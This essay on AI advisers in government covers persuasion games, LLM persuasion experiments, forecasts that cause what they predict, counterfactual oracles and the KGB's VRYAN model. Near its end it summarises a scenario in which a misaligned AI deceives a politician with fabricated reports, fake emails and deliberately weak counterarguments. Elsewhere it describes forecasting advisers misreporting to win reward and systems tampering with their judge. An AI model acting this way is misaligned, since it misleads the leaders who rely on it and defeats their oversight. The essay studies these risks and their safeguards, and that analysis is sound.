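The advice also does not make her right more often. Without an adviser she would never mobilise and would be right in seventy crises out of a hundred. With this adviser she is right in the thirty real attacks and the forty cases without a warning, again seventy in total.

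The scheme depends on the adviser's commitment to a fixed rule. Without one, an adviser that wanted mobilisation would warn every time. Its warnings would then carry no information, the president's estimate would stay at 0.3, and she would never mobilise. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the adviser in their model gains at least as much as an adviser in any other communication game, with or without commitment. In this example, therefore, no adviser can get a leader who understands its behaviour to mobilise more than 60 per cent of the time.

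The president could counter the adviser with a rule of her own. *Information Bargaining* (2025) argues that the adviser's advantage comes partly from moving first, and supports this with simulations using two language models that had reproduced published theoretical results well. If the president could commit herself to mobilising only when the probability of an attack was at least 0.8, the adviser could give at most 7.5 false warnings for every thirty true ones and still persuade her. She would mobilise 37.5 per cent of the time and be right in 92.5 crises out of a hundred. But she would have to keep her troops in barracks even after a warning that made an attack 70 per cent likely, and few presidents could credibly promise that.

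### How well the assumptions fit a trained model

A language model has something like a fixed disclosure rule, because its developer settles much of its behaviour before any particular crisis. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the similar example of a rating agency that chooses how to score hospitals before it sees the results. A government can also run the model on thousands of invented crises and count the warnings, which it could never do with a human aide.

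Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, take the opposite view. They think cheap talk fits language models better, because a model gives its advice after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders can verify. Which description is more accurate probably depends on what the government controls. A ministry can come fairly close to knowing the rule a model follows if it keeps one frozen copy and writes the instructions itself. It can be much less sure of the rule if it rents access instead, since the developer may change the model between crises.

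A leader who doesn't know the rule can end up worse off than the theory predicts. If the president wrongly believed that every warning was true, an adviser that warned in all hundred crises could get a hundred mobilisations, at least until she noticed, and the 60 per cent ceiling would not apply. The leader in the economists' theory may be hard to fool because the theory assumes she understands her adviser accurately.

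People only partly follow the theory, even when the rules are clear. In the experiments reported in *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022), participants responded to commitment in the predicted direction, but not all of them by the predicted amount. Some senders seemed not to take commitment into account, and revealed too much when the receiver could verify their information and too little when she could not.

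The assumption of a known bias is harder to defend. The finance minister knows that *b* is 0.05, but perhaps nobody, including the developer, knows a trained model's bias, which may run in different directions on defence and trade. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) on stock analysts who may or may not have a reason to talk up a share. Investors can believe such an analyst's bad news but not the good news, because a biased analyst would have given good news anyway. By the same logic, a president who suspects her AI adviser of favouring military action could trust its reassurances more than its warnings.

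Uncertainty about goals also weakens the case for approving everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) examines when a person should be willing to hand a decision to an AI system, whatever the decision is. If the system's values differ from hers, they must still be almost identical, and if their values agree, she must trust its beliefs totally. A minister who approves 81 per cent of recommendations unchecked has handed over a great deal without necessarily meeting either condition.

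Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight language models the true value of a quantity between 0 and 1, and rewarded them for getting the receiver to act on a number that was higher by a small amount, the bias. Over nearly 40,000 messages, the models hardly ever gave vague answers on their own. They typically reported the true value plus the bias. On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

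A constant exaggeration is harmless only to someone who knows its size. The receiver in the experiment was a statistical program that learned from many pairs of messages and true values, so it could subtract the bias. But a finance minister sets only a few budgets and seldom finds out what the right figure was. If she thought the adviser was unbiased, she would overspend by $0.75 billion every time, a consistent error that does not occur in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium.

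The models also had no good reason to be vague in the experiment, because vagueness would have lowered their payoff against that particular receiver. Some could be vague when asked. When the instructions stated how many intervals the theory allows, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, while the four models without extended reasoning never did. A prompt gave the models these biases, and a bias acquired in training might appear differently.

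All three games have a single adviser, but most governments have several. A second source can expose false warnings. If a reconnaissance flight found the enemy brigades withdrawing, the president would not mobilise, and the adviser's mixture of true and false warnings would fail. She can also compare the reports of advisers with opposite leanings. However, Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, extended Crawford and Sobel's game to a decision-maker with some private knowledge, and found that this knowledge can make the adviser's reports less informative. The president's own intelligence service is still valuable, but part of its value may lie in replacing what the adviser no longer tells her.

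### Language models in persuasion games

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, based a test on the theory of Bayesian persuasion. One language model, the sender, tried to move another, the receiver, towards supporting each of 475 claims taken from collections of online debates and arguments. The receiver stated its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Each sender had either one message or three rounds to persuade the receiver.

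A single message had a small effect. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest sender, moved the receiver by 0.23 points on average, and GPT-4o by 0.06. Over three rounds, these figures rose to 1.27 and 0.62. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You interpret as adapting what they disclosed. The three-round figures are probably more relevant to a president who returns to the same chatbot all evening.

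The size of the effect depended heavily on the receiver. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved a different small model, Mistral-7B, by 1.48 points. Training also made models more persuasive. When Cheng and You rewarded a model with only three billion parameters for successful persuasion, its average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It became more persuasive even with receivers it had not trained against, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one receiver.

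These results are better evidence that developers can train for persuasion than that models carry out Kamenica and Gentzkow's scheme. In the training games, the sender saw the true state before writing and made no binding promise about what it would reveal, which is closer to cheap talk. The receivers were small language models. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts and broadly found the receiver's changes of mind reasonable, but the models were not trying to persuade them. (Experiments on real conversations, described later, measure how far selective evidence moves people.)

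A follow-up paper, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), dropped the assumption that the receiver updates correctly. It used mathematical descriptions of common errors, such as neglecting how likely something was to begin with or clinging to one's first opinion. Such errors can help or hinder an adviser. If the president gave her initial odds of 3 to 7 too little weight, by taking their square root, the adviser could warn in about 65 per cent of the false alarms, and she would mobilise about 76 per cent of the time. If she moved only four fifths of the way from her first opinion to the correct one, the adviser could get her to mobilise about 55 per cent of the time.

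An adviser can exploit this only if it knows how the decision-maker reasons. Cheng and colleagues trained small models to argue for the prosecution in cases drawn from the records of London's central criminal court. Models that practised on several kinds of simulated decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than those that practised only on perfectly rational ones. The decision-makers were again language models, so we don't know how large the advantage would be with a real judge or president.

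## Forecasts that change what they predict

In the economists' games, whether an attack is coming is settled before the adviser speaks, so advice can only change how the president responds. Real wars depend partly on what each side expects the other to do. If a forecast of an attack leads the president to call up her reservists, the neighbour may see the mobilisation, conclude that she is about to invade, and strike first. The forecast would then have helped to cause the war it predicted.

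Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it leads people to act in ways that change the outcome. They give the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges him a high interest rate. The higher payments make him more likely to default. A forecast of a traffic jam can instead prevent the jam, if it leads drivers to avoid the road.

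Two technical standards apply to such forecasts. A performatively stable forecast is correct once people have acted on it, so a forecaster who studied the results would have no reason to revise it. A performatively optimal forecast has the smallest average error when its own effects are included. Neither standard depends on whether those effects are good for anyone. The loan applicant would be better off with a forecast that got him a lower rate, even if a more accurate one was available.

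### A forecast that settles at 25 per cent

Suppose a ministry's model forecasts the probability *p* of a war this year. Once leaders on both sides have reacted to the forecast, the chance of war is

*f*(*p*) = 0.10 + 0.6*p*.

If nobody reads a forecast, the chance of war is 10%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the forecast raises that chance by six points, because each side takes precautions that alarm the other.

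An analyst who studied the border and reported 10 per cent would be wrong, since her report would raise the chance to 16 per cent. If she corrected her forecast to 16, the chance would rise to 19.6, and further corrections would take it to 21.8, then 23.1. The steps shrink because the slope, 0.6, is less than 1. They end at the only forecast that matches its own result:

*p* = 0.10 + 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.10 / 0.4 = 0.25.

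Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the results of its previous version leads to a stable point like this one, if outcomes do not react too strongly to changes in the model and the measure of error meets some mathematical conditions. In this example, the developer makes every correction honestly, but together the corrections raise the chance of war from 10 to 25 per cent.

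An adviser rewarded for accuracy would act differently. Its penalty could be the square of the gap between forecast and outcome, with war counted as 1 and peace as 0. If it puts the chance of war at *p* and the true chance is *q*, its expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

| Forecast | Chance of war once leaders react | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.138 |
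| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

In this case, forecasting a zero chance of war brings the smallest penalty and also makes war least likely. But the forecast is false, because a one-in-ten chance of war remains, and a president who believed the forecast would be unprepared for that.

### Two accurate forecasts, one of which brings war

Accuracy can also conflict with peace. Suppose the president mobilises if the forecast reaches 0.5, as in the earlier example, and the neighbour mobilises in reply. The chance of war is then 0.95. If the forecast is below 0.5, both armies stay in barracks and the chance is 0.20. Forecasts of 0.20 and 0.95 are therefore both accurate.

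When a forecast equals the true chance *q*, the expected penalty simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.16 for the forecast of 20 per cent and 0.0475 for the forecast of 95 per cent. An adviser rewarded only for accuracy can therefore reduce its expected penalty by more than two-thirds by giving the forecast that brings war, even if it has no interest in war. This is because an almost certain event is easier to forecast than a doubtful one, and this adviser can affect which kind it has to forecast.

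Comparing the forecast with events would not expose the problem. An inquiry after the war would find that the adviser's 95 per cent forecast had been right, and the next president might rely on it more. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes this point more generally, constructing predictors that change outcomes even though no practical test can tell their predictions from the true results.

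This adviser, unlike the captain's barometer, can choose between two answers that fit the situation on the border equally well. Its choice changes the chance of war by 75 percentage points, and it can give either answer without stating anything false.

The example is much simpler than a real crisis, in which leaders hear many forecasts and seldom act on a single number. The adviser would also need to know how both governments would react. But the result does not depend on the kind of bias the economists studied. A government that tested its adviser only for accuracy would be selecting for behaviour it should guard against.

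### Changing the reward

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. The rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what she believes. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule that developers use to train language models to predict text.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. It shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which only one forecast is self-consistent and another forecast scores better. If the influence of forecasts on outcomes varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

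The size of the error depends on how much influence the forecaster has. Suppose a forecast of an event with two possible outcomes is scored by squared error, and each one-point change in the forecast moves the actual probability by 0.6 points. The best-scoring forecast can then differ from the resulting probability by at most half that rate, or 30 percentage points. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones was 0.10. The mathematics assumes that the forecaster knows exactly how people will respond.

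When there are only two possible outcomes, a different rule can make the error as small as the designer likes, provided she knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the rule must penalise some mistakes far more heavily than others. With the exponential rules in the proof, keeping the error in the 25 per cent example to one percentage point would mean penalising a mistake near 75 per cent about ten trillion times as heavily as the same mistake near 25 per cent. A system trained this way might learn almost nothing about moderate risks.

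When a forecast covers three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can remove the error entirely. This matters for a president, who would want to distinguish at least between peace, a border skirmish and a full war.

Even under a rule that produces honest forecasts, an adviser may have several honest forecasts to choose from. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that forecasts the chance of a bank run to readers who then decide whether to withdraw their money. A forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be self-consistent, meaning that it would be accurate once published. When there are two possible outcomes, a proper scoring rule always gives its best score to either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the adviser still has a reason to prefer one future to another.

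They suggest training the system to ignore its own influence. At each step, the developer treats the latest results as fixed and adjusts the forecast to match them. This removes the incentive to choose a convenient future, which is also the aim of the disinterested predictor described earlier. The future that comes about then depends on the first forecast. In the example with two accurate forecasts, a model that began at 40 per cent would settle at 20, and one that began at 60 would settle at 95. A slightly higher first estimate could therefore lead to war, even though no one had rewarded the model for causing one.

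Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines scores for these forecasts based on the action someone takes and what happens next. An honest adviser would tell the president that war is 95 per cent likely if she mobilises and 20 per cent likely if she does not. She needs both numbers to see that mobilising would cause most of the danger.

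But only the forecast for the action she takes can be tested. An adviser scored on that forecast could say that war is 99 per cent likely if she keeps her troops in barracks. She would mobilise, nobody would discover that the 99 was false, and the adviser would get the better score for its accurate forecast of 95 per cent for mobilising. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Othman and Sandholm that ordinary scoring rules can reward this kind of misreporting. They also cite a proposed remedy, choosing the action at random some of the time so that every forecast might be tested, but few presidents would agree to decide on mobilisation that way.

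### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, deals with the incentive by separating the answers that earn rewards from those that people read. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses a diagram of causes and effects to explain why this works.

The diagram for an ordinary question-answering system has four parts: the question, the answer, the state of the world, and the reward. An arrow runs from the answer to the world because people read the answer and act on it. Arrows also run from the question, the answer and the world to the reward, because the reward depends on whether the answer turns out to be correct. The system may therefore gain from influencing events, and it can do so through its answer. Everitt and colleagues mention a respected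 system that predicts a company's bankruptcy, frightens its investors, and so causes the bankruptcy.

To use a counterfactual oracle, the ministry submits its question, and the system stores an answer that nobody can see yet. A program then tosses a weighted coin. If it lands heads, as it nearly always does, the system receives a reward of zero and shuts down before the ministry reads the answer. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and an automatic judge later compares it with what happened and rewards the system according to its accuracy.

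Heads removes the arrows leading to the reward, since the reward is zero whatever happens. Tails removes the arrow from the answer to the world. The system therefore never has both a reason to influence events and a means of doing so. In symbols, its reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*,

where *S* is the score from a proper scoring rule and *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise. The system gets the highest expected reward by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its forecast.

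In the example with two accurate forecasts, the oracle would answer 20 per cent, assuming both armies would be as calm without a forecast as with a low one. That answer would still be accurate after the president read it, so the design would have avoided the war that a reward for accuracy encouraged.

In the example that settles at 25 per cent, the oracle would answer 10 per cent, and the chance of war would rise to 16 per cent once leaders read that answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The self-consistent forecast would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero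 for hidden forecasts but not for those that people read.

The president may be able to correct for this if she knows how strongly leaders react to forecasts, but that is hard to estimate. A forecast of what would happen without the forecast also becomes less useful the more that governments rely on it.

Training is also slow, because the system learns only from hidden answers. If the coin hid one answer in fifty, a ministry that asked one question a week would get about one scored answer a year. The developer could instead train the system on past crises, whose outcomes no new forecast can affect, but they involved different leaders and weapons. Hiding answers more often would speed up learning but would leave the president without advice in more real crises. She could not safely turn to a second oracle when an answer was hidden, because the first might then predict a world in which she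 reads the second one's answer, which would bring back the influence that the design was meant to remove.

The automatic judge also needs a clear fact to check, such as whether troops crossed a border by 31 December. It could score a forecast about whether mediation would work only if somebody attempted the mediation during a hidden round. The method also fails if the system can tamper with the judge.

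### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Forecasts can also make themselves false. As *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out, a forecast of a disease's spread may lead to drastic public health measures and then look mistaken, largely because of them.

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have about 1.4 million cases of Ebola by late January 2015 if nothing more was done. Foreign governments sent money, soldiers and medical staff, and many communities changed how they buried their dead. The whole West African epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 recorded cases. Errors in the model or efforts already under way may explain some of the difference, so it should not all be credited to the forecast. Like a counterfactual oracle, the agency had explicitly described what would happen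 if nobody acted on its warning.

A government that judges its advisers by accuracy may discourage such warnings. Suppose the chance of a civil war is 0.60 − 0.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast, because a higher forecast brings in more mediators. A forecast of 60 per cent would cut the chance to 30 per cent and look badly wrong. Only a forecast of 40 per cent would match the chance it produces. A forecast of 100 per cent would prevent the most wars, but it would be false, and governments would soon stop believing an adviser that always gave it.

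Conflict early-warning systems are meant to prompt action that stops their forecasts from coming true. Germany's foreign ministry, for example, has used a data-based system called PREVIEW to identify possible crises while diplomats still have time to act. If a country flagged by such a system stays peaceful, the forecast may have been a false alarm, or it may have helped prevent a conflict. The existence of PREVIEW does not show how often a minister has changed a decision because of it.

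### The KGB's computer model and Operation RYAN

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model to warn of conditions in which the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government later partly declassified, describes it in detail.

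The model compared the two countries' strength because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority. It reportedly used about 40,000 weighted items of data, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures. The state planning committee supplied classified data on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

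The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. Its experts believed the Soviet Union would be safe at 60, though they preferred 70, and they treated 40 as the danger line. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the Communist Party's highest decision-making body, reportedly received monthly reports based on the model. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of crossing that line.

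If Soviet leaders would really have followed that rule, the model could have caused the war it was built to warn of. The danger was greater because the score measured Soviet strength as a share of American strength and reflected little about American intentions. A weaker Soviet economy could bring the score closer to 40 even if nobody in Washington was considering an attack.

Early in 1981, the KGB used a computer program to help produce an estimate that the Soviet Union was losing ground to the United States. That May it launched Operation RYAN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear strike. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents translated files from the Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, which worked with the KGB on the project. A KGB catalogue from 1984 lists 292 indicators, including some about activity around the White House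 and in its car park. In 1983, the KGB instructed officers in London to find out how much blood the blood banks held.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, described the operation as a vicious circle. Moscow required its officers to report alarming signs even when they doubted them, was alarmed by the reports, and demanded more. If he was right, Moscow's fear of an attack led to the reports that seemed to confirm it, whether or not that fear made an attack more likely.

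Historians disagree about how much any of this affected Soviet leaders. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed their fear was real. It suspected the model would have appealed to them because it seemed scientific and almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it said the model's influence on the Politburo's thinking was "not clear", and it found no evidence that the Politburo had based any contingency plans on the results. A CIA study (1997) also concluded that the fears were probably genuine. The National Security Archive (2018), a research group that publishes declassified documents, released records from the Soviet side that support Gordievsky's description of the KGB's efforts.

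The historian Simon Miles drew on archives from former Soviet allies for *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), which argues instead that RYAN was still a research and development project in November 1983, when NATO's Able Archer exercise rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons. According to the Stasi files, a senior KGB official said that month that no central decisions about the project had been made. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, found no sign in the files that the KGB or the Stasi gave the 292 indicators numerical weights, and he saw references to software problems that they apparently never solved.

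Miles has the better evidence on how advanced the operation was because he uses records from the Soviet side of the Cold War, though the KGB's own archives remain largely closed. Even if he is right, the older model's monthly scores could have made worried leaders more worried. The model's power by Dahl's measure is unknown because nobody can say what the Politburo would have believed without it.

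During Able Archer, the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The American officers in charge of the exercise saw evidence of unusual Soviet activity and did nothing in response. The advisory board thought this was the right decision, but that the officers had made it on instinct, because nobody had told them what the activity might mean. If they had raised their own alert, RYAN's watchers would have had a real warning sign to report.

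## Whether an advisory role needs less trust than an acting one

The main reason to think an AI adviser needs less trust than an AI system that acts is that anyone who receives a warning can ignore it. The American officers in charge of the Able Archer exercise saw unusual Soviet activity and chose not to respond. If software had controlled the alert level, it might have raised the level before anyone could object.

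### The case for low trust

When an AI system only advises, someone reads its mistakes before they do any harm, whereas people find out that an AI agent has bought the wrong part or deleted the wrong file only afterwards. The reader may have information the model lacks, or may find the answer odd, and can reject it without giving a reason. Companies already treat people this way, taking advice from consultants they would never trust with the password to their bank account.

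A leader can also ask her generals, diplomats and intelligence agencies. They have different interests and often dislike one another's conclusions, so each has a reason to look for flaws in the others' advice. She can also ask another company's chatbot the same question in a minute or two.

Even a leader who has accepted bad advice needs other people to carry it out. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Within three hours the National Assembly voted to overturn the declaration, and Yoon withdrew it before dawn. There is no sign that a chatbot suggested the declaration, but the vote would have been just as effective if one had.

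### Four premises against it

People who think advising is a high-trust role can accept all of this. They doubt that the safeguards work well enough on the decisions that matter most. Their argument has four premises:

1. The decisions are of high consequence.
2. Leaders often follow the advice.
3. Nobody can check the advice in time.
4. Other advisers and institutions do not cancel its errors.

If all four are true of the same decision, an unreliable adviser can do great harm before anyone stops it.

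Records of what officials ask an advisory system would show whether they use it for high-consequence decisions. Most requests are probably for summaries and speech drafts, where a mistake is embarrassing at worst. But if a log contained ten thousand of those and two requests about a naval blockade, it would still show high-consequence use, because bad advice on those two could cause serious harm.

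Measuring how often leaders follow advice is harder, because they would have made many of the same decisions without it. Researchers could give similar officials different advice about the same case and compare their choices, which would supply both probabilities in Dahl's subtraction. They should also measure how often officials follow bad advice. A president who follows 30 per cent of recommendations might reject nearly every foolish one, or she might accept foolish ones more readily because they match what she hoped to hear.

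A ministry could test its own checking by planting known errors in briefings and recording how many its staff find and how long they take. The time matters as much as the number. Aircraft were already flying when an analyst discovered that AI had produced the report about the Chinese ship, so the discovery came soon enough, but perhaps only just.

Other advisers can offset an error only if they don't make the same one. If three advisers are each wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong in one case in a million. If all three rely on the same model, they will all be wrong in one case in a hundred. If they rely on different models that tend to give similar advice, the rate would fall somewhere in between.

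Institutions vary just as much in whether they can check a leader's decision. South Korea's parliament could overturn martial law, but an American president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Rulers have often dismissed ministers who misled them, which protects later decisions but doesn't undo those already made on the ministers' advice.

The argument's premises are easier to defend separately than together. A peace treaty has enormous consequences, but lawyers may have months to check each clause. An urgent request about a delayed shipment leaves no time for checking, but little depends on it. The argument is most convincing in a military crisis, when a leader must make a decision with very serious consequences within hours and consults only a few people.

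### An expected-loss comparison

To illustrate how the premises combine, suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 purchases of £1,000 each for a government department. An AI adviser helps a head of government with one decision that would cost £10 billion if she got it wrong.

| | Purchasing agent | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cost of a bad decision | £1,000 | £10 billion |
| Chance that the AI's choice or advice is bad | 1% | 1% |
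| Share carried out | 100% | 30% |
| Share of bad ones caught in time | 50% | 50% |
| Expected loss | £5,000 | £15 million |

The expected loss is the number of decisions multiplied by the cost of a bad one, the chance of a bad one, the share carried out and the share that nobody catches. For the adviser, that is £10 billion × 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or £15 million. This is 3,000 times the agent's expected loss, even though the leader ignores most of the advice.

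The cost of a wrong decision matters most. The adviser's one decision puts 10,000 times as much money at risk as all the agent's purchases together. With a 30 per cent adoption rate, and the other percentages the same for both systems, the adviser's expected loss is 3,000 times the agent's. If the leader followed only 1 per cent of the advice, the expected loss would still be £500,000, or a hundred times the agent's. At the 30 per cent rate, the two losses would be equal if a wrong decision cost about £3.3 million.

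The comparison is quite different when both systems deal with the same decision. An agent that could make the £10 billion decision itself, with nobody able to refuse or correct it, would have an expected loss of £100 million. Giving a person the final say cuts that to £15 million. Advising is therefore safer than acting when the stakes are equal, which supports the case for low trust. But a government deciding how carefully to vet its systems has to compare their actual jobs, and a chatbot that advises on war may need far more vetting than a program that buys office chairs.

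A government can also learn more from experience with the purchasing agent than with the adviser. The agent will usually lose between £1,000 and £9,000, so auditors can soon roughly estimate its error rate. The adviser has a 99.85 per cent chance of causing no loss. A country that faced one such decision a year would wait 667 years, on average, for its first £10 billion mistake, and until then its governments could reasonably believe the adviser was harmless.

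The leader may still be better off with an AI adviser whose expected loss is £15 million. If the human official it replaced gave bad advice 2 per cent of the time, and everything else was the same, the official's expected loss would be £30 million. The calculation supports careful testing of an adviser in a high-stakes role, and it may support using one that passes. It assumes that errors occur at random, so it does not cover deliberate manipulation.

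### How far people can check different kinds of advice

The 50 per cent catch rate hides large differences between tasks. The wording of a treaty is easy to check, though lawyers may argue about what it requires. If a model told a president that Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty obliges every ally to send troops, a junior lawyer could find the text in a few minutes and see that each member need only take "such action as it deems necessary".

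Another team can partly check a casualty estimate by examining its assumptions about troop numbers, weapons and medical care and running the calculation again. This will expose an arithmetic error but not a mistaken assumption that everyone shares. Before the Gulf War of 1991, several published forecasts predicted thousands of American casualties, but fewer than 150 Americans died in combat. A government can compare an estimate with the outcome only for the plan it carries out, so nobody learns whether the estimates for the rejected plans were any better.

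A judgement of a rival's intent is the hardest kind to check. In September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. Less than a month later, a spy plane photographed the launch sites. The photographs proved that the missiles were there, but historians still disagree about why the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent them. A rival may also be undecided, or may change his mind because of what the president does next, and then a second adviser has no settled fact to find.

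In the comparison above, the adviser's expected loss would fall from £15 million to £300,000 if people caught 99 per cent of its bad advice, and rise to £27 million if they caught only 10 per cent. A government often cannot lower the stakes in a crisis, so better checking may be the most useful thing it can do. For example, it could ask the model for claims its staff can verify, such as which brigades moved and when, and leave the judgement of intent to people who have compared several explanations.

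A president who finds an AI adviser dependable on easy tasks may trust it too much on hard ones. A model that got 1 per cent of treaty citations wrong would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting 300 in a row right, so 300 correct citations are good evidence that it cites treaties reliably. They are much weaker evidence that it understands a rival's intentions, and no government will face 300 similar crises in which to test that.

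### Rushing's post on persuasive AI in government

Cody Rushing's January 2026 post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes how an AI might exploit a user's trust. In its example, an AI tries to convince a busy politician, falsely, that her longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. The AI has often been right before. She once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and her state later spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

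Evidence against the adviser builds up over a month. Her chief of staff mentions that he has hardly been at work. An AI-fabricated think-tank report makes his foreign policy advice look consistently poor. She receives emails, some of them fake, in which constituents demand action on the issue he told her to ignore. When she asks the AI for the case for him, it gives her the weakest arguments available. The accusation is surprising, but many of the AI's true claims were too, so she has no particular reason to investigate this one.

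Rushing deliberately assumes very capable and hostile systems. They do every remote job better than people, speed up AI research a hundredfold, and try hard to make officials believe particular falsehoods, perhaps because a foreign state has tampered with their training. Rushing argues that, on these assumptions, a politician would have a strong incentive to believe whatever her AI told her, because rivals who trusted theirs would work faster than she could if she kept stopping to check. A second AI might expose the lie, but only if it was inclined to and could see what the first had told her. Rushing suggests setting up systems with conflicting goals to catch each other's lies, and avoiding large shared memories through which copies of one model could coordinate across a government.

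The story shows how leaders' reliance on advice, the difficulty of checking it and the failure of other sources to correct it could all have the same cause, though it is not evidence that any of this will happen. When an AI is useful, people come to trust it and check its advice less, and it also writes much of the material they would have checked that advice against.

One commenter replied that human technical advisers are often biased too, for example by exaggerating threats in their own field or favouring one party. Politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, the commenter said, but this has not destroyed democracies. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became too confusing for leaders to follow, even with the help of opposing advisers, and the simple default choices became catastrophic. The commenter also asked what catastrophe an AI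 could cause through persuasion that human advisers had not already caused.

Rushing answered that an AI would be both an executive assistant and a trusted adviser. It would summarise the documents and conversations that reached the politician, and it could influence many other decision-makers at once, which few human advisers have managed. Politicians have mostly judged human advisers' claims and motives themselves, but they might leave that to AI too. Rushing had no specific catastrophe in mind but thought that many decisions, none of them disastrous alone, could be disastrous together. The commenter then accepted that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer to such capable systems, but attributed this to the systems' competence rather than their persuasiveness.

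The disagreement was therefore largely about how capable the AI would be. The commenter's historical point is good evidence that democracies can survive biased advice, but survival is a low standard. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. American democracy survived the war that followed, but more than 100,000 people were killed. Historians dispute how much the estimate affected the decision to invade. Governments also vet human advisers before showing them secrets and can prosecute them for leaks, so they do not treat advising as a low-trust role.

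### The dispute among AI company leaders

In the autumn of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began to argue publicly about how much decision-making should pass to AI. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on an October lecture at Harvard by Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures. He said the industry largely accepted that AI would take increasing control of companies and governing bodies, because people thought this was inevitable rather than because they thought it was good. Ball rejected that view, and in November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus*, as his personal opinion.

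Ball also thought that people who held this view had expected AI to displace humans faster than it has. He said that someone who heard about today's systems five or ten years ago would probably have predicted much higher unemployment. This gives some support to the commenter who doubted that AI advisers would be much worse than human ones, since capable AI has not automatically taken over people's roles. But employment figures are weak evidence of influence, because a minister can keep her job and still approve whatever a model recommends.

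Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that many people at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, thought humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Supporters compared this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions.

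Executives at rival companies had already argued for human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that losing all agency and control in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

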